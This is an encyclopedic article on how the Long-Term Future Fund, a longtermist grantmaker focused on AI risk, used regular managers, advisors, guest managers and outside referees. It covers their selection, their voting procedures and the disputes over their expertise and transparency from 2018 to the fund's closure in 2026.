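# Guest fund managers and advisors of the Long-Term Future Fund

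## The fund and the three roles in its decisions

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that paid for work on humanity's long-term future, mostly on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its remit was broadly longtermist. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The fund was part of EA Funds, an organisation that pools donations and has people who know a field well choose the grants. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, an average of about $43,000 per grant.

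Much of the money went to individuals and small projects. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and $30,000 for Alex Turner's doctoral research. It also recommended larger sums for established organisations. In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to work on a mathematical theory of alignment and another researcher $3,579 to study how long institutions last.

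Regular fund managers made most of these choices. From 2018 the fund also had named advisors, and from 2021 it took on guest fund managers for one or more grant rounds at a time. How much either group could affect a grant depended on the procedure, which changed a lot as the fund grew.

### From one manager to a committee

Nick Beckstead ran the fund alone until autumn 2018. He was also a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation, and could make most of the grants he wanted with its money. By July 2018 the LTFF held more than $1 million and had announced only one grant, of about $14,000. That month a critic on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, objected that donors had no schedule for grants and few updates, and that Beckstead favoured established organisations although the fund had promised on its web page to support new ones. The critic asked for more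 managers and urged people to withhold donations in the meantime. Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would use up the balance. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if a qualified one came forward.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that had created EA Funds, replaced Beckstead with a committee that autumn. It gave four reasons for using teams: they would put more total effort into finding and vetting grants, have more time to publish their reasoning, bring a wider range of views and personal contacts, and give more people in the movement experience of grantmaking. The last two reasons were used again in 2021 to argue for guest managers. Matt Fallshaw chaired the first committee, whose other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as one of two advisors. CEA treated the change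 as a pilot, and left its Global Development Fund with a single manager as "something of a control group".

Fallshaw left in mid-2019 and Wage became chair, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). Asya Bergal, then a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, succeeded Wage in February 2021. Her main change was to replace three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Bergal reported that the fund grew from 211 applications and 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020 to 878 applications and 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. She stepped down in 2023, when EA Funds was trying to become more visibly independent of Open Philanthropy, where she also worked. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, took over the fund, at first temporarily.

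In August 2026 the managers announced that they were closing the Long-Term Future Fund. The outgoing lead gave three reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*: other funders had moved into AI safety, the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them, and some of the grants they most wanted to make created legal trouble for CEA. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applications and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. The managers chose not to pass on the old name because, the lead explained, the fund's record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". If that is right, it matters a great deal whose judgement counted in each decision, and how.

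### How an application became a grant

Habryka described one round in the discussion under the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report. The committee put all of its close to 100 applications into a spreadsheet with a column for each member and advisor, and encouraged everyone to score each application from −5 to +5. People scored mostly on their own and abstained where they had a conflict of interest.

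The committee then met by video and discussed every application that at least one person had liked. Members agreed on who would interview applicants or contact references, and brought the results to the next meeting. Between meetings, Habryka discussed individual cases one to one with other members, including disagreements about whether certain approaches could work at all. Scores changed considerably as a result. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

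Some members were unhappy with this because a proposal that everybody found vaguely good could beat one that somebody was really excited about. Halfway through the round, the committee tried a different spreadsheet, in which each member suggested grants for two slices of the budget, one of 15 percent and one of 45 percent. Grants in the 15 percent slice went ahead mostly at that member's discretion, unless another member vetoed them. The committee then added grants from the 45 percent slices until the money ran out. With five members, the 15 percent slices alone could have covered three quarters of the budget.

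The committee adopted the second method, but this only added one grant and removed another. That is some evidence that the exact voting rule mattered less than who was on the committee, but it is weak because the same people had already spent weeks discussing the same applications.

By the August 2019 round, each member could enter a suggested amount as well as a vote. The managers were still testing whether votes or budgets worked better. Any member could also veto any recommendation, which was a much stronger power than giving it a low score.

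The committee could only recommend grants, even when it was unanimous. CEA then checked that it could make each payment and that the grant fitted its charitable purposes. Habryka expected one or two of the 23 grants in April 2019 to fail for logistical reasons and the rest to go through, so these checks seem to have been more about legality and practicality than merit.

The fund stopped having long discussions as applications increased. Bergal wrote that by 2023 most applications were looked at by only one fund manager, with her providing a "second eye" as chair. She said the fund's culture had gone from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". The chair had once been little more than the manager who assigned applications, but by then the job also involved tracking deadlines and checking other people's evaluations, and Bergal had become a bottleneck.

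The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes a later scoring rule. A "principal investigator" assessed each application and scored it on the same scale from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold varied between 2.0 and 2.5 before rising to 2.9.

An average of 2.9 is a very different threshold from the combined score of 3 used in 2019, which five members could reach with an average of 0.6. Using an average also gave the investigator much more influence. If nobody else scored an application, the investigator's score was the average, subject to the chair's judgment. Someone who joined the fund for a few months and investigated a dozen applications under this system could therefore have more influence on those applications than a permanent member had on a typical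 application in 2019.

### Telling the roles apart

Readers can tell the roles apart reasonably well by whether a person scored applications, signed the published reasoning, served for a fixed term and appeared on the fund's public list. The table includes outside referees. Managers consulted them about single grants, and they are easy to confuse with advisors.

| Role | Scored applications | Signed grant reports | Term | Public list |
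|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular fund manager | Yes | Yes | Open-ended until 2021, then two years | Yes |
| Guest fund manager | Yes, with extra review | EA Funds promised to print their names | One or more grant rounds | No standing list |
| Advisor | Invited to in early 2019; probably not later | Not in April 2019 or November 2020 | None announced | Yes, under a separate heading |
| Outside referee | No | No | A single grant | No |

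A regular fund manager was a standing member of the committee, usually with a full-time job elsewhere. Bergal put the typical commitment at 3 to 10 hours a week. In the April 2019 report, the member most excited about a grant normally wrote the case for it under their own name, if they had time. Managers had no defined term until EA Funds (2021) introduced two-year appointments, after which a manager could reapply. The first grant cycle was a probationary period.

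Guest fund managers did the same kind of work for a shorter time and under closer supervision. EA Funds expected them to be less experienced, and said that other managers would have to evaluate their recommendations further before a final decision. Even so, guests seem to have voted on grants themselves, rather than only drafting opinions for others to vote on. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report records that Evan Hubinger, then a guest, took no part in "the voting or final discussion" on one grant because of a conflict of interest. There would have been little reason to record this if guests never voted.

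EA Funds decided not to keep an up-to-date list of guests on its website, mainly to save effort, and planned to name them in its grant reports instead. When a reader asked why the guests' identities were secret, EA Funds said they were not, and the first guests' names were added to the announcement. Applicants still could not count on knowing in advance which guests would be on the team.

The advisors' role is less clear. Both CEA in 2018 and EA Funds in 2021 listed them separately from the committee, and neither said whether they could vote. According to Habryka's account of the 2019 spreadsheet, both advisors at the time had their own columns for scores, so the committee invited them to score applications as its members did, for at least the first part of that round. Whether they filled in their columns is unknown. Habryka mentioned only "fund members" when he described the veto and the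 budget method that produced the final list, so the advisors may have had a say in the first scores but not in the final allocation.

There is stronger evidence for later years that advisors had no vote, but this is still an inference, since none of these sources states such a rule. In a public question session in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) attributed its recommendations to "a team of volunteer Fund Managers", named all five, and thanked its advisors separately. The same five managers signed the reasoning in the November 2020 grant report. EA Funds' draft conflict-of-interest policy, shared in 2021, allowed a manager who had withdrawn from a vote to keep giving input "just like an informal reference/advisor", which suggests that advisors gave opinions without voting. When the Long-Term Future Fund later advertised for a full-time chair, it grouped advisors with donors,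 grantees and other foundations as relationships for the chair to maintain, and counted grantmakers and operations staff among the people inside the fund or close to it.

An outside referee had a narrower role than any of these, and was often an expert in the subject of one application. When the Long-Term Future Fund made its first anonymous grant, to a doctoral student, in November 2020, it asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher it described as "unaffiliated with the fund", to review the grant as a safeguard for donors. All the managers had already agreed to the grant, and Shah thought it was clearly above the bar for funding.

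Referees could still matter a lot. Habryka doubted that Turner's research would get far on the core problems of alignment, and wrote in 2019 that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of that size, without the endorsement of other researchers. For Kosoy's $100,000 grant, he relied mainly on outside references because he had not been able to fully understand her research agenda himself. People without a vote strongly influenced both decisions, so an advisor without a vote could also have influenced a grant.

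## The advisors: who they were and what they did

At least six people held the title of advisor to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Centre for Effective Altruism named the first two, Nick Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer, when it set up the committee in autumn 2018. The fund listed its advisors again in a public question session in December 2020, and EA Funds listed them when it announced new managers in March 2021. An undated EA Funds staff page lists Asya Bergal as an advisor, so it probably dates from after she gave up the chair in 2023.

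| Date | Advisor | Main post at the time | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | Nick Beckstead | Program officer, Open Philanthropy | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Autumn 2018 | Jonas Vollmer | EA Foundation, a separate charity | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| December 2020 | Nick Beckstead | Program officer, Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
| December 2020 | Nicole Ross | Not given | Long-Term Future Fund |
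| December 2020 | Jonas Vollmer ("occasional advice" only) | Head of EA Funds | Long-Term Future Fund |
| March 2021 | Nick Beckstead | Program officer, Open Philanthropy | EA Funds |
| March 2021 | Nicole Ross | Not given | EA Funds |
| March 2021 | Matt Wage | Not given; had just left as the fund's chair | EA Funds |
| Undated, probably 2023 or later | Catherine Low | Centre for Effective Altruism | EA Funds |
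| Undated, probably 2023 or later | Nicole Ross | Centre for Effective Altruism | EA Funds |
| Undated, probably 2023 or later | Jonas Vollmer | Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students | EA Funds |
| Undated, probably 2023 or later | Asya Bergal | Open Philanthropy | EA Funds |

No end date is known for any of them. Beckstead and Wage had left by the time of the undated list. According to his EA Forum biography, Beckstead joined the FTX Foundation in November 2021 to run its Future Fund, a new longtermist grantmaker, and resigned a year later when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He may have stopped advising the LTFF at either point, or at some other time. A description of the LTFF on the funding platform Manifund, from the period when Caleb Parikh was temporarily running the fund, mentions advisors from Open Philanthropy and CEA "among others". That fits the undated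 list but is too vague to date it.

Most of the advisors also advised other funds. In 2018 Beckstead also advised the EA Meta Fund, which funded projects that support the effective altruism movement itself. All three LTFF advisors of March 2021 also advised the Meta Fund's successor, the EA Infrastructure Fund. On the undated list, Low advised three funds, Ross and Vollmer advised two each, and only Bergal advised the LTFF alone.

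### Continuity and expertise

CEA said Beckstead would stay on as an advisor to the Meta Fund to provide "continuity to donors" and lend the new team his expertise. For the LTFF, CEA wrote only that he would also stay on as an advisor, and that Vollmer would join him in offering "further expertise".

Beckstead offered continuity, since he had run the fund alone and knew what a much larger foundation was already funding. Of the five people who led the fund, all except Matt Fallshaw went on to advise it or its successor. According to a comment under the Centre for Effective Altruism's June 2019 announcement, Fallshaw left because he was too busy with his work at his company, Bellroy, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group.

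The case for expertise is weaker, at least for expertise in the research the fund paid for. None of the six seems to have been working as an AI safety researcher while on the list. They mostly knew about grantmaking and the organisations around the fund. A commenter called Dunja raised this problem within days of the first appointments.

### The 2018 dispute over expertise

In the comments under CEA's announcement, Dunja asked what qualified the new team to assess research, and which experts it would invite if it was not qualified. Fallshaw, then the chair, answered that he had followed the field for more than ten years, had sat on MIRI's board and was spending nearly half his time on MIRI's projects. He said he had picked the managers partly for their intelligence, knowledge and connections. When they did not know enough to assess a grant, they would consult Beckstead, Vollmer and outside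 experts, choosing people to suit each application.

Dunja was not satisfied, and argued that someone deciding whether to fund vaccine research has to judge whether the methods can reach the goal, what the team will do if they fail, and whether the applicants have missed important work by others. In Dunja's view, only people with a research record in that field can do this. Beckstead had a doctorate in philosophy, which did not make him an expert in AI, or even in most of philosophy. Vollmer's background was in medicine, economics and charity evaluation. Dunja suspected that funders in the movement mostly went by how trustworthy and enthusiastic applicants seemed, and had already criticised the EA Foundation for funding research without expert review.

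Another commenter pointed out that no university awards doctorates in safeguarding the long-term future. Dunja replied that the right expertise depends on the project, so an ethics proposal needs ethicists and an AI proposal needs people from the relevant area of AI. Dunja argued that no fixed team could cover everything, so the managers should work like journal editors, who make a first selection and then find suitable reviewers for each paper.

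Dunja wanted expert review of every research project that got through the first selection. Fallshaw had already promised it for cases where the managers felt out of their depth. His reply largely deals with the complaint about the two advisors, because it matters much less whether Beckstead or Vollmer could have reviewed a proposal if the right outsiders review it. It doesn't deal with the complaint about procedure, because people who don't know a field well are often bad at noticing what they have missed, and an enthusiastic manager may see no need to ask an expert.

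Later grants varied in how much they relied on outside advice. Oliver Habryka acknowledged that outside researchers were decisive in the grants to Alex Turner and Vanessa Kosoy. In the spring of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Toby Bonvoisin $18,000 for the first seven months of a doctorate on how respiratory viruses spread in hospitals. Bergal, a computer scientist by training, had a call with him about his motivations and plans, and decided that he was likely to go on to longtermist work. She does not mention any advice from an epidemiologist in her write-up. This is close to what Dunja had complained about, although the grant was small and Oxford had already offered him a place.

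The fund sought more expertise mainly by adding managers. In September 2020 it said it had looked for people with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research so that it could assess grants in those areas more carefully. It appointed Bergal and Adam Gleave, who was doing a doctorate in AI safety. EA Funds planned to keep using outside advice for other risks, such as pandemics, because there were too few applications in each area to justify a specialist manager.

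The argument continued under a 2023 update from EA Funds, where a commenter with experience in airborne disease transmission complained that effective altruists tended to get their knowledge from "value-aligned" people, even when the main experts were elsewhere. A representative of the fund asked which pandemic grants had been mistakes. The commenter offered to talk privately but did not want to dispute particular grants in public, so the complaint is hard to assess.

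### Advisors in the grant reports

The committee's first round came soon after Fallshaw's promise. *November 2018* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) explains how the fund divided $95,500 after a very short application period. It lists all five managers as authors and no advisors. The managers' stated reasons for the grants drew on public material, their own conversations with applicants and what some of them knew privately about the people involved. The largest grant, $40,000, went to MIRI. It is unclear whether Fallshaw took part in that decision, and the managers cited no outside opinion of MIRI's research.

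This is weak evidence that the advisors did nothing. The managers had more than 50 applications from smaller projects and didn't have time to assess many of the promising ones, so they may have skipped consultations they would normally have held. They may also have asked Beckstead or Vollmer for an opinion without crediting it. A few months later, both advisors had their own columns in the committee's scoring spreadsheet, which suggests the managers wanted their views.

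The way the managers wrote their reports makes advice hard to trace. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, as in April, the manager who most strongly supported a grant usually wrote its summary. Habryka wrote every summary that EA Funds published for the November 2019 round. An advisor's opinion would normally have appeared only if the manager writing the summary thought it worth mentioning.

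The spring 2021 round is a better test because the write-ups are long and the managers said openly whom they had consulted. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report describes conversations with a student at a Cambridge laboratory about its shortage of computers, with biosecurity researchers about a pandemic app, and with former participants in a training camp. The fund also asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI to check an anonymous grant. None of the write-ups mentions a view from Beckstead, Ross or Wage. Managers who reported a chat with one student would probably have reported a decisive opinion from an advisor, so the three seem unlikely to have had much effect on individual grants in that round. They could still have advised on strategy, recruitment or what other funders were doing, which would not appear in a write-up of a single grant.

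### Power through other posts

Some advisors had real power over the fund through their other jobs, most clearly in the appointment of managers. In early 2021 a committee of four chose Bergal as chair and Habryka and Gleave as managers. Its members were Beckstead, Vollmer, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and Owen Cotton-Barratt. EA Funds described the committee as some of CEA's trustees plus its own executive director, so Vollmer was there as director and Beckstead, presumably, as a trustee. Members stayed out of some discussions because of conflicts of interest, though it is not known which ones.

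Helping to choose three people who would decide on grants for two years gave Beckstead and Vollmer much more influence than commenting on a few applications would. They would have had that influence even if neither had ever been an advisor. The advisors' role in the earlier appointments, in June 2019, is less clear. The Centre for Effective Altruism agreed those appointments with the chairs of the funds after consulting managers and "external advisors", who may or may not have included the two on the LTFF's list.

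Vollmer also had a direct say over some of the fund's money through the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship, a new programme to help people start longtermist projects. In November 2020 Jade Leung asked the LTFF to commit up to $200,000 as seed money for projects from its pilot. The managers agreed before they knew what the projects would be. A committee of four chose the projects: Vollmer for EA Funds, Zabel for Open Philanthropy, Kit Harris for Longview Philanthropy and Sjir Hoeijmakers for Founders Pledge. Vollmer could veto the use of the LTFF's share. Bergal wrote in the fund's report that she was comfortable with this because she trusted the four grantmakers' collective judgment.

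Seven fellows applied with five projects and asked for $464,500 in total. The committee approved up to three grants worth at most $182,000, but only one applicant, Josh Jacobson, had accepted by the time of the report. He had asked for $106,000 to spend a year researching practical ways to keep people working on important problems productive and safe, from cleaner air to preparing for earthquakes. The LTFF and Open Philanthropy each covered half the cost, or $53,000. The committee split the grant into two instalments and made the second conditional on a satisfactory progress report after six months, so the LTFF first paid $26,500 and set aside another $26,500. Its original commitment had been about an eighth of the $1.65 million it granted in that period, while the first payment was less than 2 percent of that amount.

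Vollmer voted for the grant and wrote the public case for it. He liked Jacobson's detailed plans and thought the research could save several organisations from doing the same work separately. He worried most that it would lead them to spend too much on small risks. He put the chance of a San Francisco earthquake at about 2 percent a year, the share of residents it would kill at 0.03 percent, and the share of those deaths that people could prevent at 30 percent. Multiplied, these give a preventable risk of death of about two in a million per year, which he considered tiny.

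In this case Vollmer had more influence over an LTFF grant than most of the fund's managers did. But his veto only let him stop the fund from supporting a project, and he was one of four people deciding which projects to support. He had the veto because he represented EA Funds, which had left him off the fund's advisor list by March 2021. The case is therefore good evidence of what the head of EA Funds could do, but almost no evidence of what advisors did.

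Zabel also advised the fund's leaders, though she was on none of the four lists. She sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that EA Funds was legally part of, and supervised Bergal at Open Philanthropy. According to EA Funds, she met Parikh regularly and advised him on everything from everyday problems to strategy. Open Philanthropy had paid EA Funds' entire operations budget for the past year and a substantial part of the LTFF's grants, so advice from a board member who worked there would have been hard to ignore.

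In 2023 EA Funds ended these meetings and instead set up meetings with a board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy. It also decided it would probably not let anyone working there chair a fund. Advising was apparently still allowed, since Bergal's entry on the undated list gives Open Philanthropy as her employer.

### Parikh and the successor fund

When the LTFF closed in 2026, Parikh did much the same as Beckstead had in 2018. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF*, he told donors he planned to advise the new Transformative AI Fund and hoped this would carry over some of what the managers had learned. EA Funds confirmed the role when it launched the new fund, but did not describe any duties or mention a vote. Lowe Lundin, a former head of AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund.

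Parikh kept more power than Lundin over the LTFF's remaining money. He and the other LTFF managers would make the final decisions on the larger share, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a joint funding platform that Habryka had started. Lundin could only make recommendations on that share. Lundin is in charge of the new fund's own grants, with Parikh as the advisor.

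## Why guest managers were introduced and how they were chosen

By early 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund needed more people to evaluate applications, and occasional opinions from advisors were not enough. In November 2020 it had received three times as many applications as in its previous round, and twice as many good ones, based on the managers' average scores. EA Funds as a whole received a record number of applications that month and an even higher number in March 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund expected to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021, up from $1.4 million in 2020. Its regular team had shrunk from five managers to three.

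EA Funds planned to appoint more regular managers over the following months. It also decided to try guest managers, and three joined the LTFF for March and April 2021, doubling the team. EA Funds said it would use that first cycle to decide how far to continue the scheme.

### The case for guests

EA Funds argued that new people would bring different perspectives to grant decisions and expand a network of informal advisors to cover more subjects. It also wanted to train grantmakers, since the judgment people developed as guests would be useful at Open Philanthropy and in many other jobs. Finally, it could try out promising but less experienced candidates before it next needed a regular manager.

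The LTFF clearly needed more varied knowledge. EA Funds acknowledged that the regular managers mostly knew about AI and macrostrategy, the study of which broad priorities matter most for the long-term future. A commenter, MichaelA, wanted at least one member who spent at least half their effort on other longtermist problems, such as pandemics or nuclear war, and thought that one or perhaps two of the three guests would qualify. But a guest who left after two months could fill the gap only temporarily. When another commenter raised a similar imbalance at the EA Infrastructure Fund, Vollmer answered that he wanted more permanent managers with other views and "not just guest managers".

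EA Funds expected the use of guest managers to have two drawbacks. The chair and staff would have to spend a lot of time choosing and training guests, and the other managers would have to check their recommendations. Donors and applicants would also know less in advance about who was making decisions.

Training and trial periods took up the regular managers' time straight away, when they were already short of it. The fund would benefit only later, if guests went on to make more grants or do other useful work. It is therefore unclear whether a first-time guest saved the regular managers any time.

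In a question session that the EA Infrastructure Fund opened in June 2021, a commenter suggested that EA Funds give promising people small sums to grant on their own. The person who answered for the funds preferred to appoint guest managers, because discussion and voting had stopped several grants that would probably have done harm and had let through others that this person had wrongly opposed. But appointing guests took a lot of time, and this person was unsure how many more the funds would appoint.

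### Nominations, tests and references

EA Funds said only that its process for choosing guests was "very similar" to the one for regular managers. It had run the regular process from December 2020 to February 2021 for the LTFF, the Infrastructure Fund and the Animal Welfare Fund together. EA Funds received 66 applications from new candidates in that process, and some existing managers reapplied. It gave no separate figure for guests.

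It began by asking existing managers, trustees and advisors to nominate people, and sent the nominees a job description and an application form. Nominees could also suggest others. Candidates then took work tests or submitted something similar they had already written, for example for a job application to Open Philanthropy. In the tests, they evaluated a grant and proposed ideas for "active grantmaking", which means helping to create projects instead of waiting for applications. Candidates for chair also set out a strategy for their fund. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded the work without knowing who had written it.

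EA Funds used interviews, references and internal discussion to settle its remaining doubts. The four-person committee that included Vollmer and Beckstead then made the appointments.

The committee struggled to decide how much weight to give the tests. A good candidate might have had an off day, but relying on informal references could produce an echo chamber. It compromised between the two, but was not sure this was right. It also found that more experienced candidates usually had less time to offer. That may have been less of a problem with guests, since a busy researcher can find time for two months more easily than for two years.

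It isn't known which of these steps the guests went through. EA Funds mentioned the time the chair and its own staff spent evaluating the guests, so the trustees on the committee may have played a smaller part. Some guests may have been among the 66 applicants.

Managers had previously worked as volunteers, but Bergal said in the comments under EA Funds' announcement that they could now choose to be paid $40 an hour as contractors. She did not mention guests separately, but if the same rate applied to them, a guest who worked 50 hours would have cost $2,000. Three such guests would have cost $6,000 in a period when the fund made $1.65 million in grants, so supervisors' time was scarcer than money.

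### Should anyone have been able to apply?

Brian Tan, another commenter, thought the private process had been sensible for regular managers but asked EA Funds to consider public applications for guests. Tan argued that many people might suit the role but not know anyone who would nominate them.

Vollmer replied with an estimate. If 200 people each spent an hour applying, that would take 200 hours in total. EA Funds might appoint about five of them, who would each work for about 50 hours, or 250 in total. He thought it was probably not worth spending 200 hours of applicants' time, plus staff time, to improve how the fund used those 250 hours.

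This comparison treats an hour spent applying as worth about as much as an hour spent choosing grants. If the six managers of spring 2021 had shared the $1.65 million equally, each would have been responsible for about $275,000. The applications would have taken 40 hours for each guest appointed, or $1,600 at the fund's own pay rate of $40 an hour. A guest whose choices were 0.6 percent better would have made up for that. The improvement needed would actually be higher, because guests worked under supervision and many applicants' time was worth more than $40 an hour. Still, comparing the two totals requires some estimate of how much a better guest would improve the grants.

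Vollmer also counted only the 50 hours of the guest's term, although two of the three reasons for having guests were about what they would do afterwards. A guest who became a regular manager and worked five hours a week for two years would give the fund about 520 more hours. Applicants might benefit too. Tan hoped to learn about grantmaking from the questions, and thought a 5 to 10 percent chance of success was worth up to an hour of work. In Vollmer's example, the average chance would have been 2.5 percent.

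Tan then proposed a quicker version, in which everyone would fill in a ten-minute form and only the best 10 to 30 candidates would complete the hour-long application. With 200 people, this would take about 43 to 63 hours, less than a third of Vollmer's figure. Vollmer agreed that it could be a good idea if EA Funds found a faster and more reliable way to screen people. Screening was the real difficulty, since staff would still have had to pick 30 people out of 200 with very little information.

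His best evidence for keeping the process private was that people recommended directly to EA Funds did substantially better on the work tests, on average, than people recommended by other candidates or community members. But both groups had been recommended by someone, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how people without connections would have done. With only five places to fill, the average also matters less than the few best candidates.

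Vollmer told Tan that the existing process would have considered someone with Tan's connections. He knew some of Tan's work and believed that some of EA Funds' informal advisors had spoken to Tan before. But Tan had asked about people without such connections, and this assurance did not apply to them.

EA Funds later moved closer to Tan's view. In November 2023 the EA Animal Welfare Fund publicly invited applications from prospective guest managers, including junior people who wanted experience. It offered $60 an hour for terms of three to six months, and expected the application process to take up to seven hours. It also paid candidates for their work samples, which shifted part of the burden that worried Vollmer from applicants to the fund.

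The LTFF had a short form for people interested in becoming fund managers by August 2023. Caleb Parikh wrote in a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the managers planned to skim the responses and approach anyone they were really excited about. There is no sign that the LTFF ever held a public round for guests. EA Funds' undated careers page, *We are currently hiring for the following roles*, lists past searches for an LTFF chair and for Animal Welfare Fund guests, but none for LTFF guests.

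### The guests' names

EA Funds first published its announcement on 23 March 2021 without naming the guests. Peter Hurford asked that evening why it was keeping their identities secret. Habryka replied that he didn't know. He didn't think anyone had told him to keep the names secret, and said he would post them in 24 hours unless somebody objected.

Vollmer posted them himself less than 90 minutes later. He had not expected anyone to mind waiting two months for the grant reports in May, and the guests had changed several times that round, which made a public list "a bit of a hassle" to maintain. He was willing to consider a list if enough people wanted one.

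Habryka's confusion and Vollmer's quick answer suggest that nobody meant to hide who the guests were. But under the original plan, applicants would not have learned who judged them until after the decisions were made. EA Funds' draft conflict-of-interest policy required managers to report their own conflicts to the chair. An applicant who knew the guests' names could have pointed out a conflict that a guest had missed or failed to mention.

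The plan also depended on prompt reports. In their report *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues named a guest who had served in June and July, but acknowledged that the report was substantially delayed. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed reports and moved the fund to a database of grants because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. The fund still published occasional reports but no longer had a regular place to name its guests.

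### Later views of part-time managers

The fund was still using guest managers in August 2023, when Bergal described the strain on its part-time managers in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Applications had roughly quadrupled since 2020 and were arriving year-round, so managers with other jobs could no longer plan for one busy period per round and had to track many separate deadlines. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median response time was 29 days.

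Bergal was writing about all the managers, but some of the problems she described were probably worse with guests. She estimated that the time she spent on each application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been on the fund, and guests usually left before they could work with little supervision. Rolling applications also removed the short, busy rounds that the guest scheme had been designed for.

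She had become less hopeful about solving the shortage by hiring weaker candidates, who sometimes rejected grants she thought would be really good or missed serious problems. She could not tell from a summary whether this had happened, so she felt she had to read the full application herself. She did not say that any guest was weak, but EA Funds had expected guests to need this kind of checking, which added to the work of the person who was already holding up decisions.

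Rebecca Kagan, a former regular manager, agreed with much of this in the comments but wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. In her experience, managers had little time, training or support but "a fair amount of power". She said they relied on their personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get funding. She had left because of her work on the board of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed, and did not return because she had become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. She thought the fund had recruited its managers from "too narrow of a pool", though she noted she had not done the hiring.

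Her criticism also applies to the private selection of guests. Guests could bring new opinions, but if they came from the same circles as the regular managers, they would tend to know the same applicants. Their short terms also gave them little time to learn how to assess strangers.

Parikh said in a reply that the fund had tried more junior managers with "mixed success", but did not say whether these included guest managers. The experience had made him less keen to hire people close to the hiring bar, but keener to create junior posts and increase management capacity. Joel Becker, a grantmaker on Manifund, suggested training junior managers to spot possible harms and letting them approve low-risk grants on their own. This would have reduced the supervision needed, but only if they could reliably tell which grants were low-risk. Parikh thought some grants that looked marginal to some people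 looked quite harmful to others, particularly more experienced managers.

In October 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) advertised publicly for a full-time chair. It said that relying entirely on part-time managers had many advantages but made the fund less reliable and less able to plan or move quickly.

Parikh set out the advantages in the 2026 post announcing the fund's closure. He wrote that the fund had largely relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it wanted to pay for, such as research or running organisations. Full-time grantmakers, he argued, have little direct contact with that work. They rarely know a field deeply without many years of prior experience, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook, and their past commitments can make it hard to change course. He accepted that dedicated staff were better at processing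 many small grants and coordinating with operations teams.

Bergal was less convinced that people doing good research or other direct work should also take on grantmaking, and thought her doubts had made her worse at recruiting them. Guest terms partly addressed this concern, because a researcher could contribute for 50 hours without making a lasting commitment. Parikh did not mention guests, but his argument supports using them more for their knowledge of a field than for the number of applications they could process.

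## Who served as guest managers and what the records show of their influence

At least eight people served as guest managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, four in 2021 and five in 2023, with Daniel Eth in both groups. There were probably more, since Bergal wrote in 2023 that a number of guests had joined and left while she was chair, and the names from August 2021 to early 2023 are missing.

| Guest | Known dates as guest | Background | Later role at the fund |
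|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Eth | March–April 2021; August 2023 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; later self-employed, mainly on AI governance | Co-wrote the report on grants to March 2024 |
| Ozzie Gooen | March–April 2021 | Forecasting tools | None known |
| Evan Hubinger | March–April 2021 | AI safety research at MIRI | Regular manager, probably from mid-2021 |
| Luisa Rodriguez | June–July 2021 | Research on nuclear war and the collapse of civilisation | None known |
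| Lawrence Chan | August 2023 | ARC Evals, which worked on safety standards for AI companies | Co-wrote the report on grants to March 2024 |
| Clara Collier | August 2023 | Managing editor of the journal *Asterisk* | Co-wrote the same report |
| Lauro Langosco | August 2023 | Doctoral student in AI safety, Cambridge | Co-wrote the same report |
| Thomas Larsen | August 2023 | Head of the Center for AI Policy | Co-wrote the same report |

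The 2023 names come from *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, an appeal to donors by Linch and calebp (2023), the forum names of Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh. Zhang listed five LTFF managers as guests and only two, himself and Habryka, as regular managers. Even counting Parikh and Bergal, who was still chair, guests seem to have been a majority of the team. Langosco and Chan had joined in the months before the appeal to work mainly on technical AI safety applications, and Collier had joined for her knowledge of communications and longtermism in general.

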